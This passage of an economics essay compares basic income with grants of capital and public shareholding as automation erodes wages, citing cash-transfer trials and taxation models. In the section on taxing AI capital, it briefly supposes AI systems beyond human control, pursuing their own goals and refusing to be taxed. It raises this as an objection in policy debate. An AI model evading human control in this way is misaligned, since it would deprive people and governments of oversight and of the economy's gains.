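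The American political philosopher John Rawls adopted the term and much of the argument. He objected that a capitalist welfare state, even a generous one, lets a small class control the economy and, through it, much of political life. Such a state helps those who did badly after the market has distributed income. Rawls wanted to spread productive assets and education widely at the start, so that people could deal with one another as equals. He believed democratic socialism might achieve this too, so his argument against concentrated control doesn't require individuals to hold the shares.

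### Why not give people cash and let them buy shares?

Anyone who wanted more control could use a UBI to buy shares, or even a family farm. Trammell and Ho therefore ask why the state should choose for people, and they compare the question to the old debate over food stamps and cash. They find three possible reasons. The first is behavioural bias, since people who grew up able to work for wages and used to trusting the state might save too little of their payments or invest them badly. The second is the effect on others. If the owners of drones and robots could use them to dominate everyone else, each person who held some capital would help protect her neighbours. The third is economies of scale, since a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers can't get into and vote millions of people's shares as a block.

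These arguments are reasonable, but they support restricted or collective ownership rather than the kind most people would recognise. People who are too short-sighted to save cash may also sell their shares, so the argument from bias supports an asset that they cannot sell. The argument about protecting neighbours also supports a ban on sales, because a woman who sells her shares to a billionaire gets the full price while other people bear part of the harm. Economies of scale favour one big sovereign fund over millions of private accounts. To justify giving people capital to use as they please, one has to value that freedom.

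The American law professors Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott use this argument to defend their plan for a "stake". *Why Stakeholding?* (Ackerman and Alstott, 2004) proposes giving every American citizen $80,000 at 21, in four yearly instalments. Recipients would need a high school diploma and a clean criminal record, and could spend the money on anything. A yearly tax of 2 percent on personal wealth above $230,000 would pay for the stakes at first. Later, people who had done well would repay their stake with interest when they died.

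They regard the stake as each citizen's share of what earlier generations built up, and as an inheritance for people whose parents have none to leave. Much of their argument is about timing, because young adults make decisions that shape the rest of their lives when they have almost no assets. One of their examples is a 21-year-old who needs $20,000 to train as a car mechanic. He would have to save every cent of a $400 monthly basic income for more than four years, but with a stake he could start at once.

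Ackerman and Alstott also argue that a lump sum can be exchanged for a regular income, but not the reverse. A person with $80,000 can buy an annuity, under which an insurer pays a fixed sum every month for life. They assume it would pay about $400. A person with $400 a month could not exchange it for $80,000, because advocates of basic income want to forbid this. Ackerman and Alstott compare the ban to a spendthrift trust, which a wealthy uncle might use to keep an unreliable nephew from getting at the capital. In their view, the ban insults the majority who would use the money sensibly, and the mechanic might end up pledging his payments to a loan shark.

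### The case for a regular income

Van Parijs first replies that the $400 is what one person's stake might buy from an insurer, on what he considers a generous assumption about interest rates. A finance minister would instead compare the two schemes at the same total cost. People aged 21 make up a little less than one forty-second of Americans between 21 and 65, so the money needed to give each of them $80,000 would give everyone in the wider group only about $160 a month. A basic income of $600 a month would cost as much as stakes of about $300,000. Unlike the stakes, it would also reach people who were already 45 when their jobs disappeared.

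He adds that a stake repayable with interest is a loan, and that the equivalent basic income is zero. That seems too harsh, since people who end up poor would not have to repay. The stake would work more like a loan with insurance against failure, which is useful to anyone who wants to take a risk.

His more important objection is that some people will waste their stakes or spend them on the wrong course, house or business, and that young people with good schooling, helpful parents and useful contacts are the least likely to do so. The same $80,000 is therefore worth more to those who already have advantages, and a policy meant to equalise opportunities might do so much less than it appears to. A basic income that nobody can sell or pledge protects people from losing everything at once. It can also encourage them to take sensible risks, because someone who is sure of next year's income can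 afford to start a business that may fail, and a bank may be more willing to lend to her.

Van Parijs also rejects the idea that only the stake redistributes wealth. Economists routinely count a worker's future pension as part of her wealth, and he sees no reason to treat a secure basic income differently. This is persuasive as long as the income is secure. Even then, its holder can't sell it in an emergency, use it to outvote a company's directors or withhold it from anyone, so it does little about the concentration of power that troubled Meade and Rawls. Meade eventually saw room for both asset ownership and a basic income. His later blueprint for a fair economy included an equal dividend for everyone, which the state would pay from the returns on assets it owned.

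Both sides in this debate were writing about an economy with jobs. Ackerman and Alstott would keep a person who gambled away her stake from starving, but they would expect her to work for anything beyond that. If she could not find paid work, one bad decision at 21 might cost her the only capital she would ever have. The mechanic's training also pays off only if somebody still hires mechanics. The loss of wages therefore makes a regular income more valuable as protection against ruin. But recipients would have no earnings to save from, so a payment that covered only rent and food would leave them without property for life.

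## How can either be paid for when there are few wages to tax?

In June 2016, Swiss voters rejected a basic income. Campaigners had suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult and 625 for each child, which the Swiss government expected to cost about 208 billion francs a year. Around 128 billion would have come out of earned income. A worker on 6,000 francs a month, for example, would have given up 2,500 and received the same sum back as basic income. Savings on existing benefits would have covered another 55 billion, leaving a gap of 25 billion. If that worker lost her job to a machine, the state would still owe her 2,500 francs a month but would have no pay to take it from. With no wages at all, the gap would grow to about 153 billion francs a year.

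Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying each person in the United States $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. The cost would be roughly a sixth of GDP.

A richer economy would not automatically bring in the money, because the United States taxes capital income lightly. New investment faces low rates, owners can put off tax on capital gains until they sell, and some people evade tax. Dynan and colleagues assume that $100 of extra income brings the Treasury about $26 if the richest fifth of households receive it as a mix of pay and profits, but only about $15 if they receive it all as capital income. In their most drastic scenario, faster growth lowers federal debt after thirty years by 49 percent of GDP, compared with 94 percent if the extra income had included pay.

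### Slowing automation to keep the wages

A government could try to save its tax base by slowing automation. The economists Philip Bond and Lukas Kremens compared this with letting automation go ahead, taxing the gains and redistributing them, and found that redistribution does better. Their result favours transfers over delay, but they did not test grants of assets, which might do better still.

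A model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) suggests how much might be lost by delaying automation. In a scenario where automation greatly raises productivity, a tax high enough to stop it lowers total consumption by about 15 percent and the capital stock by 39 percent. But households with few skills and little wealth consume less with automation than without it, because it lowers their wages and they own almost nothing that gains in value. They would be right to prefer the tax unless they received a share of the larger output.

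A profit tax might raise revenue without slowing automation, so it might not protect jobs. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms automate too much because the workers each one dismisses are also other firms' customers. A proportional profit tax doesn't change their choice. If a firm would earn $120 million by automating a warehouse and $100 million by keeping its staff, a 30 percent tax leaves it $84 million or $70 million, so it still automates. A basic income doesn't change the choice either, and only a charge on each automated task would.

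A tax on the excess profits from AI raises less money if firms respond by supplying less AI. In one version of Wossnig's simulation, this response reduces output to about 78 percent of its untaxed level. The tax still collects about the same share of output, but total revenue is lower because the economy is smaller.

Kreamer (2025) examined which taxes a majority of workers would vote for as automation spread. In the long run, they would tax capital more heavily than labour to pay for a partial basic income. During the transition, though, they would do best to lower both capital taxes and transfers, presumably because more capital would then build up. The gain is worth only 0.7 percent of workers' consumption, which seems too small to justify lowering transfers just as jobs disappear.

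### Taxing spending, then taxing machines

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood divide the future of taxation into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. The most that a tax on labour can then raise, as a fraction of everything the economy produces, is

*(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))*

where *α* is capital's share of income and *ε* measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If *ε* is 0.5 and workers receive 60 percent of income, the ceiling is about 46 percent of output. If workers receive 10 percent, it is under 10 percent, however high the tax rate.

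Korinek and Lockwood would replace the lost revenue mainly with a tax on consumption. Someone who inherited a fortune pays the tax when she spends the money, just as someone who earned a salary does. The tax also doesn't reduce the return on saving. With a 50 percent consumption tax, $150 buys $100 worth of goods today. If that $150 is invested at 10 percent, it becomes $165 and buys $110 worth next year, so the saver still earns 10 percent. A 50 percent tax on investment returns would cut that to 5 percent and discourage the saving that funds more machines.

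The tax could greatly equalise living standards if the state paid out the proceeds equally. If one of two people owns everything an economy produces, worth $100,000 a year, a 100 percent consumption tax doubles prices and funds a payment of $50,000 to each. The owner can then buy goods worth $75,000 at pre-tax prices, and the other person can buy $25,000 worth. At a rate of 900 percent, they would get $55,000 and $45,000 worth. Without labour, nothing in the basic model limits the rate. In practice, people would evade the tax, trade on black markets or make more things at home. Once such problems limit the rate, Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on ordinary capital income is worth the harm it does to saving.

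They also want higher taxes on rents, which are returns beyond what an owner needs to keep supplying something. Land, radio spectrum and monopolies all yield rents. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. But it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risk that paid off.

Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all current American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. Adding a $15,000 basic income would raise the rate above 60 percent, unless the payment replaced existing benefits.

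Even at 900 percent, one person in the example would still own everything. In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would do no economic damage in a fully automated economy. But they point out that if large fortunes earn higher returns than small ones, all the capital still ends up in very few hands. A consumption tax can therefore pay for a comfortable basic income, but it does little to change who owns the companies and collects nothing from an owner who never spends.

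That last problem defines Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, in which AI systems, or a handful of owners who already have everything they want, control most capital and reinvest what it earns. Earnings from data centres pay for more data centres, and very little is spent on consumer goods, where the state could tax it. The government therefore has to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because cutting too much now leaves less to cut later.

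In the simplest version of their model, the best share of AI capital for the state to take each year equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. If $100 of AI capital grows to $120 over a year, the state takes $4.80 for people to live on and leaves $115.20 to grow. The best rate doesn't depend on how fast the capital grows. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also means that future people will be richer and need the money less, and in this version the two effects cancel. If people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time, the second effect is stronger, and the best rate would be about 11 percent with capital growing by 20 percent a year.

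In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the published comment on an earlier draft of their paper, Weinzierl (2025) asks why an AI beyond human control would let anyone tax it.

That objection applies mainly where AI systems pursue goals of their own. If a few people own the machines and reinvest everything, they are still subject to the law, so the size of the tax depends largely on whether they have enough influence to keep it low.

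Weinzierl, an economist at Harvard Business School, is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood about taxing capital while people remain in charge. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, although standard theory implies they shouldn't. He suspects they do so because citizens accept an economic system more readily when the people who gain most from it visibly contribute.

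He also doubts that a basic income would help societies cope with the loss of work, and would rather spend the money on large earnings subsidies. Korinek and Lockwood reply that tying payments to work makes people better off only if work has benefits that workers overlook or that go to others. Neither side discusses mobility, but the subsidy could help it by restoring an income that people could raise by their own effort, even if the state paid most of it.

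### How good would the machines have to be?

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates how productive AI must become before the public share of its profits could pay for a basic income without new taxes. The latest version, retitled *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, puts the threshold for a payment worth 11 percent of GDP at 5.6 times the productivity of earlier automation. That assumes the state captures about 15 percent of the profits, as Nayebi estimates it does now. If it captured a third, the threshold would fall to 3.2 times. For a payment worth 5 percent of GDP, the threshold would be about 3.3 times at the current share and 1.9 times at a third.

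If the state receives 15 percent of capital income and needs 11 percent of GDP, capital income must be at least 73 percent of GDP. If the state receives one third of capital income, 33 percent is enough. Operating costs raise both figures. The rest of the model calculates how productive AI must be for capital to earn that much, assuming that no new kinds of job appear, that the range of tasks machines can do stays fixed, and that people save a constant fraction of output.

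Much of Nayebi's result depends on the assumption that better AI increases the weight of automated tasks in the economy. Without it, more productive machines would reduce capital's share of income, because tasks in the model complement one another, as they do in the model by Aghion, Jones and Jones. A reader who doubts the assumption has little reason to trust the multiples, though the 73 percent figure would still hold.

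Nayebi also finds that monopoly lowers the threshold, because less competition means larger profits for the state to share. But a government that relied on those profits to pay everyone's income would have a reason to protect the monopolies, which conflicts with the goal of keeping economic power dispersed.

### Taxing profits or owning shares

A state that taxes profits already has something like a stake in every company. When a firm earns $100 million and pays 21 percent in tax, the Treasury receives $21 million. The owner of 21 percent of the shares would get the same amount if the firm paid out all its profits. Dynan and colleagues call this an implicit ownership position, and a higher tax rate makes it larger.

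They think actual shares could add to this. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but giving up a public shareholding would probably meet more legal and political resistance. Voters may also see dividends as income they have earned and taxes as money taken from someone else. Tax avoidance does less harm to a public shareholder, which gets part of whatever a company saves by moving patents and profits between countries.

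Whether shares redistribute anything depends on how the state gets them. Suppose a public fund borrows $1 trillion at 4 percent and buys shares at the market price. The sellers are as rich as before, but hold $1 trillion in cash instead of shares. If the shares return 7 percent, the fund keeps $30 billion a year after interest, or about $88 per American, as a reward for taking a risk. If the shares fall by 30 percent, the public loses $300 billion and still owes the full $1 trillion. Dynan and colleagues describe such a purchase as a leveraged bet. They warn that budget forecasts could include the expected gains without allowing for the risk, which could lead politicians to spend money that never arrives. A profits tax also brings in less in a bad year, but it doesn't require the state to risk borrowed money.

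Now suppose that companies worth $10 trillion must issue new shares to the fund until it owns a tenth of them. The fund then holds $1 trillion in shares, and the existing owners keep $9 trillion. At the same 7 percent return, the public gets $70 billion a year, or about $205 per person. If share prices fell 30 percent, the public would still have $700 billion in shares it never paid for. A gift of shares has the same effect, except that the donors decide how much to give. The state can also use taxes to buy shares on the market, but then the tax redistributes the money and the shares are only the form in which the state keeps it.

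These sums are small compared with the cost of a basic income. A fund earning 7 percent a year would need about $73 trillion, roughly the value of the US stock market, to pay every American $15,000 a year.

Dynan and colleagues mention proposals for AI companies to pay a one-time tax in their own shares. Legislators would have to decide what counts as an AI company, which gets harder as banks and retailers start to use AI too. A one-time levy on existing wealth does little economic damage if people don't expect it and believe it won't be repeated. Korinek and Lockwood don't consider such a levy practical, because investors would expect a government that had imposed one to do it again.

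They are much more favorable to sovereign wealth funds, universal basic capital and windfall clauses, which are voluntary promises by AI companies to share exceptional profits. They want these in place before wages collapse, as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn modest returns and wages still provide tax revenue. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should pay out most just as that revenue disappears. This is a good argument for a fund even if the fund buys shares at the market price, since insurance can be worth having without making a profit on average. The argument is weaker for windfall clauses, because they depend on companies keeping an expensive promise when those companies are most powerful.

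### Would the capital stay?

People care more about where they live than about where their money is invested, so a tax on capital drives investment away faster than a tax on wages drives out workers. Most owners can shift their investment by building their next factory somewhere else, without moving an existing one.

Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment into the other. With returns of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after around a decade. With returns of 100 percent, which they think an economy of self-replicating robots might produce, this takes no more than a year.

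Fast obsolescence would speed this up. At Albrecht's depreciation rate of 30 percent a year, an existing data centre would lose half its value in two years if nobody replaced the equipment. Automated factories also wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, and some might operate at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

International agreement on a minimum tax would help, but Trammell and Patel expect it to become harder to reach. Today's tax havens have small economies, so large countries can pressure them. A haven that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow the countries trying to pressure it. Land can't be moved abroad, but a tax on land and other natural resources can't raise more than the income they produce, which is currently a small share of total income.

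Capital flight can make a wealth tax look better at reducing inequality than it is. Wossnig finds that part of the equality wealth taxes appear to produce in the simulation comes from rich people moving their capital abroad, and that this part grows with the tax rate.

A consumption tax is much harder to escape in this way because the customers don't move. If a family in Lyon pays for an AI tutor, France can tax the subscription wherever the computers are. For a country with no large AI companies, this may be the only substantial source of revenue available. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within such a country is the same whether the gains go to foreign owners or to autonomous AI.

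A public fund would also keep receiving dividends from a company that moved abroad, as Trammell and Ho noted. The new host country could tax the profits first, or the controlling owners could move the valuable business into a private company in which the public has no stake. But the fund would still own its shares, whereas the government would lose the company from its tax base.

Getting the shares is difficult. If a country demands a tenth of every new AI company, founders can set up elsewhere, just as they would to avoid a tax. A fund that pays the market price gives them no reason to leave, but it redistributes little. It could redistribute more by buying widely before prices reflected how much AI would eventually earn, since today's shareholders would then unknowingly sell some of the future gains to the public. To do this, a government would have to judge AI's future better than the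 market did, and invest a great deal of public money on that judgement while most voters still had jobs.

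## Do regular cash payments help people and their children move up?

In 1996, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, began dividing part of its casino profits equally among its members. Nobody had to be poor or out of work to qualify. The payments averaged about $4,000 a year per adult, and members could not sell the right to receive them. The scheme worked much like a small UBI, though the money came from a business the tribe owned.

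The epidemiologist Jane Costello and her colleagues happened to have been following 1,420 local children since 1993, when the children were 9, 11 and 13 years old. About a quarter were Cherokee. *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2008) used this study to compare the youngest Cherokee children with the oldest, and Cherokee children with their non-Cherokee neighbours. The youngest Cherokee children spent about six years of childhood in a household that received the money and the oldest about two, while their non-Cherokee neighbours received nothing. If the youngest Cherokee children later did better than the oldest, and the neighbours' children showed no such difference, the money is the most likely reason.

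In the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year added about a year to a child's schooling by age 21 and cut the chance of a minor offence at 16 or 17 by 22 percent. Children from families that had not been poor gained much less, and relative mobility requires poorer children to gain more than others.

According to North Carolina Health News, Costello found that the number of Cherokee children in poverty had halved by 2001, and that behavioural problems among them had fallen by 40 percent, to about the rate among children who had never been poor. A decade later, those who had been youngest when the payments began were less likely to have developed mental illness or addiction. India Education Diary's *UC Irvine-Led Study Highlights Positive Impact of Cash Transfers* reports that a later study found casino-funded payments raised American Indian children's reading and maths scores.

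Besides funding the payments to Cherokee parents, the casino created jobs and paid for tribal services. The tribe also put each child's share of the profits into a trust fund, which the child could collect at 18 with a high school diploma or at 21 without one. This gave teenagers a reason to stay in school that an ordinary basic income would not, and the youngest had the most money waiting. In effect, the children received a capital endowment on top of their parents' transfer, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed to how the children fared.

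Akee and colleagues think much of the benefit came from changes at home, where parents got on better with their children but did not spend more time with them. Cash could still improve these relationships in an economy without wages. The extra year of schooling would be worth much less, because its main financial reward is a better job. Avoiding addiction or a criminal record would still be valuable, and might matter more for a family's rank if people had to live on capital they could squander.

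### Two other groups of children

Between 1911 and 1935, American states paid "mothers' pensions" to poor women, mostly widows, who were raising children alone. *The Long-Run Impact of Cash Transfers to Poor Families* (Aizer, Eli and colleagues, 2016) traced the sons of applicants over their whole lives. Sons of accepted mothers lived about a year longer than sons of rejected ones, stayed in school for about a third of a year more and earned about 14 percent more as young adults. The comparison may understate the benefit, because officials often rejected women who had other support, so the rejected families were probably a little better off to begin with. If automation ended most wages, the gain in earnings would disappear, but cash payments could still lengthen children's lives.

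These boys grew up when a poor family could lack food, and the state offered little other help. The most careful recent American trial with young children has had much less encouraging results. In Baby's First Years, researchers recruited 1,000 low-income mothers in four metropolitan areas shortly after they gave birth, in 2018 and 2019. They randomly assigned 40 percent of the mothers to receive $333 a month and the rest $20. The payments were planned to last 40 months, but the researchers extended them twice, to more than six years, according to the AEA RCT Registry.

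Mothers who received $333 spent more money on their children in the first three years, and more time on early learning activities, according to *Effects of a monthly unconditional cash transfer starting at birth* (Gennetian, Duncan and colleagues, 2024). But the children were doing no better by age four. *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children’s Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on language, self-control, social and emotional problems, brain activity, early literacy, spatial perception or diagnoses of developmental problems. Infants in the higher-paid group had seemed to show more high-frequency brain activity at age one, but *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity* (Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on its main measure at age four.

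The two groups' payments differed by $313 a month, or $3,756 a year. That is close to the Cherokee payment in dollars, but it bought much less because prices had risen, and a Cherokee couple received two payments. The pandemic also disrupted these children's early years, and both groups of mothers could receive emergency aid from the government. The Cherokee gains appeared in adolescence and concerned school attendance and crime, which can't be measured in four-year-olds, and by June 2026 Baby's First Years had listed no results for older children. Still, the Baby's First Years results should lower confidence that a few hundred dollars a month will reliably change a child's prospects, because they come from a randomised trial and the Cherokee results do not.

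### A thousand dollars a month for three years

Between 2017 and 2025, at least 122 American pilots paid a guaranteed income to more than 40,000 people in total, according to *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute. In the 30 randomised trials with published results on employment, the share of people in work rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. But only four of those trials paid the income to at least 500 people, and small trials can easily miss modest effects.

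*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) describes a much larger trial run by the research organisation OpenResearch. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40 when they joined, and their household incomes had averaged about $29,900 a year. The larger payment was worth about 40 percent of that average.

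Recipients worked somewhat less than the control group. They were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job, worked one to two hours less a week and had about $1,800 less a year in income apart from the payments. Their partners also worked fewer hours. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure.

The trial showed little sign that security lets people hold out for a better job, start a business or retrain, as supporters of basic income often hope. The quality of recipients' jobs did not improve, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out a rise in average wages of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more willing to take financial risks and more interested in starting a business, but not significantly more likely to have started one. The businesses they did start were small, such as printing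 T-shirts or running a vending machine. Recipients in their twenties may have spent a little longer in education, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The payments made it easier to move to a different local labour market. About 12 percent of the control group moved, and the payments raised this share by 1.8 percentage points. The new places did not generally offer better work.

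Recipients used most of the money to live better at the time. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that measured spending rose by about $310 a month, with the largest increases in food, rent and transport. Recipients also spent a quarter more on gifts and loans to relatives and on charity. They probably spent much of the remaining money on purchases that the surveys missed.

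Recipients also built up $1,000 to $2,300 in additional financial assets, but they borrowed more, partly to buy cars. Bartik and colleagues estimate that net worth fell by about $1,000, and can rule out a rise of more than about $5,700. Each recipient received $34,200 more than a member of the control group over three years, so net worth rose by at most about a sixth of the extra money.

That is a serious problem for anyone who expects transfers to spread wealth. In the earlier example, a household with nothing began to catch up because it saved half of its $10,000 dividend, or $5,000 in the first year. If it saved a sixth, it would put away about $1,700, and the typical recipient in this trial seems to have saved even less.

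The payments lasted only three years, and many of the young adults who received them had bills to pay and less than $1,000 in savings at the start, so the results may not apply to an income for life. But standard economic theory predicts that people will save much of a payment they know will end. These recipients mostly didn't, so it would be surprising if a permanent payment, which gives them less reason to save, had led them to save more.

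The drop in work matters less for this comparison because people without wages have no earnings to give up. A household would keep each full dollar instead of 72 cents. Any gains through jobs would also disappear, but the trial produced almost none.

Health is the benefit one would most expect to persist if wages ended, but the results were disappointing. The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?* quotes a companion study in which Miller and colleagues found no improvement in physical health and could rule out even very small improvements. Mental health improved at first, but by the second year recipients were no better off than the control group. Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. Akee and colleagues attribute the Cherokee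 gains to better parenting, so some benefits may yet appear when these children are older.

### The same money monthly or all at once

Cash has had larger economic effects in poorer countries. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, reports on a review of 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries. On average, cash raised recipients' incomes, assets and school enrolment, and they worked more. People in these countries often know of a profitable investment but cannot get the money to make it.

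The charity GiveDirectly set up the most direct test of whether it matters how the money arrives. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, assigned 295 villages in rural Kenya at random to four groups. In 44 villages, every adult was to receive $0.75 a day, paid monthly, for twelve years. In another 80, adults received the same monthly amount for two years. In 71, each adult received about $500 within two months, which was worth the same as the two-year stream, and 100 villages received nothing. (Two of the paper's five authors are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.)

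The researchers surveyed the villages after nearly two years. By then, all three paid groups had received about the same amount of money, and only those on the twelve-year plan still expected much more. The table shows how each group changed relative to the villages that received nothing.

| Form of payment | Number of businesses | Business income after costs | Business and farm assets |
|---|---|---|---|
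| Lump sum | +20% | +65% | +29% |
| Monthly for twelve years | +14% | +52% | +36% |
| Monthly for two years | +5% | +27% | +16% |

*Percentages calculated from the village totals in Banerjee and colleagues. The two-year group's changes in businesses and assets could be due to chance.*

Most of the new activity was in small shops. People did not work fewer hours overall, but many stopped working on other people's farms to work for themselves. The differences in the table between the lump sum and the twelve-year stream are small enough to be due to chance. But household income rose by about 50 percent with the lump sum, significantly more than with the twelve-year stream.

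This is remarkable because the promised payments were worth much more than the lump sum. At an interest rate of 8 percent, twelve years of payments were worth about $2,060 per adult when they began, against $500 for the lump sum. The economist Andrew Zeitlin, who was not involved, made a similar point in OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023). Van Parijs's argument for treating regular payments and a lump sum as equivalent depends on people being able to borrow easily against a promised income. If they could, the recipients of the long stream could have opened larger shops straight away, but their borrowing did not increase.

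Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which some households could run a profitable business but must first pay a large fixed cost. Suppose a shop costs $2,900 to open, adjusted for Kenyan prices. The lump sum, adjusted the same way, was about $3,000 per household, enough to open the shop at once. A household that received about $131 a month would have to save all of it for 22 months. If the payments lasted two years, they would end just as the shop opened. If they lasted twelve, the owner could spend another decade of payments on stock, and neighbours could afford to buy it. When the researchers halved the cost of the shop in their simulation, all three groups opened one.

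Many households on the long stream built their own lump sums by joining savings clubs, in which members each pay in a fixed amount at every meeting and take turns collecting the whole pot. Their yearly contributions rose by about a fifth of the value of the cash they received, far more than in the other two groups. A stream that people trust to continue can therefore encourage saving, at least where there is something worth saving for, despite what one might expect from the American results.

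Recipients of the two-year stream spent more of it on their families, and young children's physical growth improved only in this group. Exam results improved significantly only with the lump sum. This partly fits the pattern Balakrishnan et al. (2025) describe in evidence from around the world, where small, frequent payments tend to improve food security and larger ones tend to build assets.

Depression fell in all three groups, but only about half as much with the lump sum as with the twelve-year stream. Lump-sum recipients who had put everything into a shop had no further payments to rely on if it failed. Recipients of the long stream were happier than people in villages that received nothing, but felt less in control of their own lives. Banerjee and colleagues find this puzzling, and it may not recur elsewhere, but it fits Meade's worry about people who depend on the next payment.

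The Kenya study also tested mobility directly, which is rare. The researchers measured how closely a household's assets and consumption after two years matched its position before the payments, and found no substantial difference between villages that received payments and those that did not. Households that received payments had more, but those that started ahead generally stayed ahead. Two years is a short time, and the study measured movement within adult lives, not between generations. Still, one would expect this result from equal payments.

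Land helps to explain who kept the gains. The prices owners put on their land rose by 15 to 20 percent, and improvements and purchases did not explain most of the rise. The gap between better-off and poorer households narrowed in other kinds of wealth but not in total wealth. If a basic income raises land prices in the same way in an automated economy, part of it will end up with existing landowners.

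*Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses when the pandemic coincided with a lean farming season. They still suffered less hunger, sickness and depression than people in the other villages. The payments provided food and peace of mind directly, without depending on customers as the businesses did.

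An automated economy could permanently close the shops, since a village kiosk would have to compete with businesses that needed no staff. People could still invest in companies, but anyone with access to a broker can buy a few dollars' worth of an index fund at a time, so a monthly payment would work nearly as well as a lump sum for anyone determined to invest it. The lump sum would keep its advantage only if the best investments had high minimums, as private companies often do, and $500 would not meet those minimums.

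## Do one-time grants of land or capital change where families end up?

The lump sum in Kenya was about $500, and researchers surveyed the villages after nearly two years. In an 1832 lottery, the US state of Georgia gave winners land worth far more, about as much as the median family's total wealth. Economists have traced the winners' children and grandchildren over nearly half a century.

### A land lottery in Georgia

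Georgia took the land from the Cherokee, whom the government later expelled in the forced march known as the Trail of Tears. Every white man aged 18 or over who had lived in the state for three years got one draw in the lottery, and men with wives or young children got two. Officials filled one drum with about 85,000 slips with names on them. A second drum held the same number of slips, of which 18,309 each gave the location of a 160-acre parcel and the rest were blank. Winners paid $18 to register a claim. The prize was close to a gift of cash, because they could sell the claim at once without farming the land or even visiting it.

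Almost every eligible man entered and the winners were drawn at random, so any later difference between winners and losers should be due to the prize. In *Up from Poverty?*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2013) found more than 14,000 men in the 1850 census who would have been eligible and looked for their names on the state's published list of winners. Because matching by name produces some mistakes, they repeated the exercise with fathers from South Carolina, who could not have entered, and found that those whose names matched a winner's were no richer than the others.

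Eighteen years after the land lottery, winners were on average about $750 richer than losers, roughly five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. This figure counts only land and enslaved people, the only kinds of wealth the 1850 census covered. The average parcel was worth between $464 and $716 in 1850, so winners as a group had kept the value of their prize.

The poorest third of lottery winners were as poor as the poorest third of losers. If we rank each group separately by wealth, a winner in the middle had about $200 more than a loser in the middle, and a winner three-quarters of the way up had over $500 more than a loser at the same point. Wealth was more unequal among the winners than among the losers, although the lottery had given rich and poor men the same chance of a prize.

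Bleakley and Ferrie tried several explanations for why nearly all the winnings disappeared among the poorest winners. Winners who ended up poor had claimed their parcels about as often as the others. The cost of starting a farm can't have been the obstacle, because many men were farming with much less than the prize was worth. Bad luck doesn't explain enough either, because poor men would have had to face about a 15 percent chance of ruin every year. At that rate, more than 80 percent of them would have been left with almost nothing after a decade, but this happened to only about a quarter of the very poor in the 1850s.

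Their preferred explanation is that the men who would have been poor without the prize lacked the skill, patience or caution to keep it. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody can observe how rich a winner would have been if he hadn't won. Some poor men may have used their prize to rise while an equal number of better-off winners lost everything, and the bottom third would then look the same.

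### The winners' sons and grandsons

Bleakley and Ferrie (2015), in *Shocking Behavior*, followed the next two generations. Winners had slightly more children than losers but were no more likely to send them to school. Winners' sons were no wealthier than losers' sons in 1860 or 1870, and in 1880 they were no more literate and had no better occupations. Winners' grandchildren were no more literate either, and slightly fewer of them attended school.

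Some poor winners did use the money as advocates of capital grants hope. Wiley Webb, an illiterate farmer who made chairs and baskets to support his family, won a plot in a companion lottery for land thought to contain gold. He sold it within days for $10,000 and announced that he would educate his children. A few years later, an acquaintance reported that he was doing so. He had also bought a farm and two enslaved people. Most winners received far less than Webb, but enough to pay for several years of school.

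In the same group of families, fathers with 10 percent more wealth had sons with about 1 to 3 percent more. If money itself had caused this, winning money should have helped the sons too. Bleakley and Ferrie conclude that something else passed down through families, such as habits, abilities or connections, helped both generations prosper.

The Georgia records are better evidence about schooling than about inheritance. The fathers averaged about 51 years old in 1850 and could expect to live at least another twenty years, so many sons may not have inherited anything by 1870. If a father had divided the extra $750 equally among his children, each would have received about $140. The estimates can't firmly rule out that sons were richer by that amount, but they make it unlikely that the money had grown much. In an economy without wages, an heir would depend on the sum he finally inherited, which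 the Georgia records cover least well.

### Land for people freed from slavery

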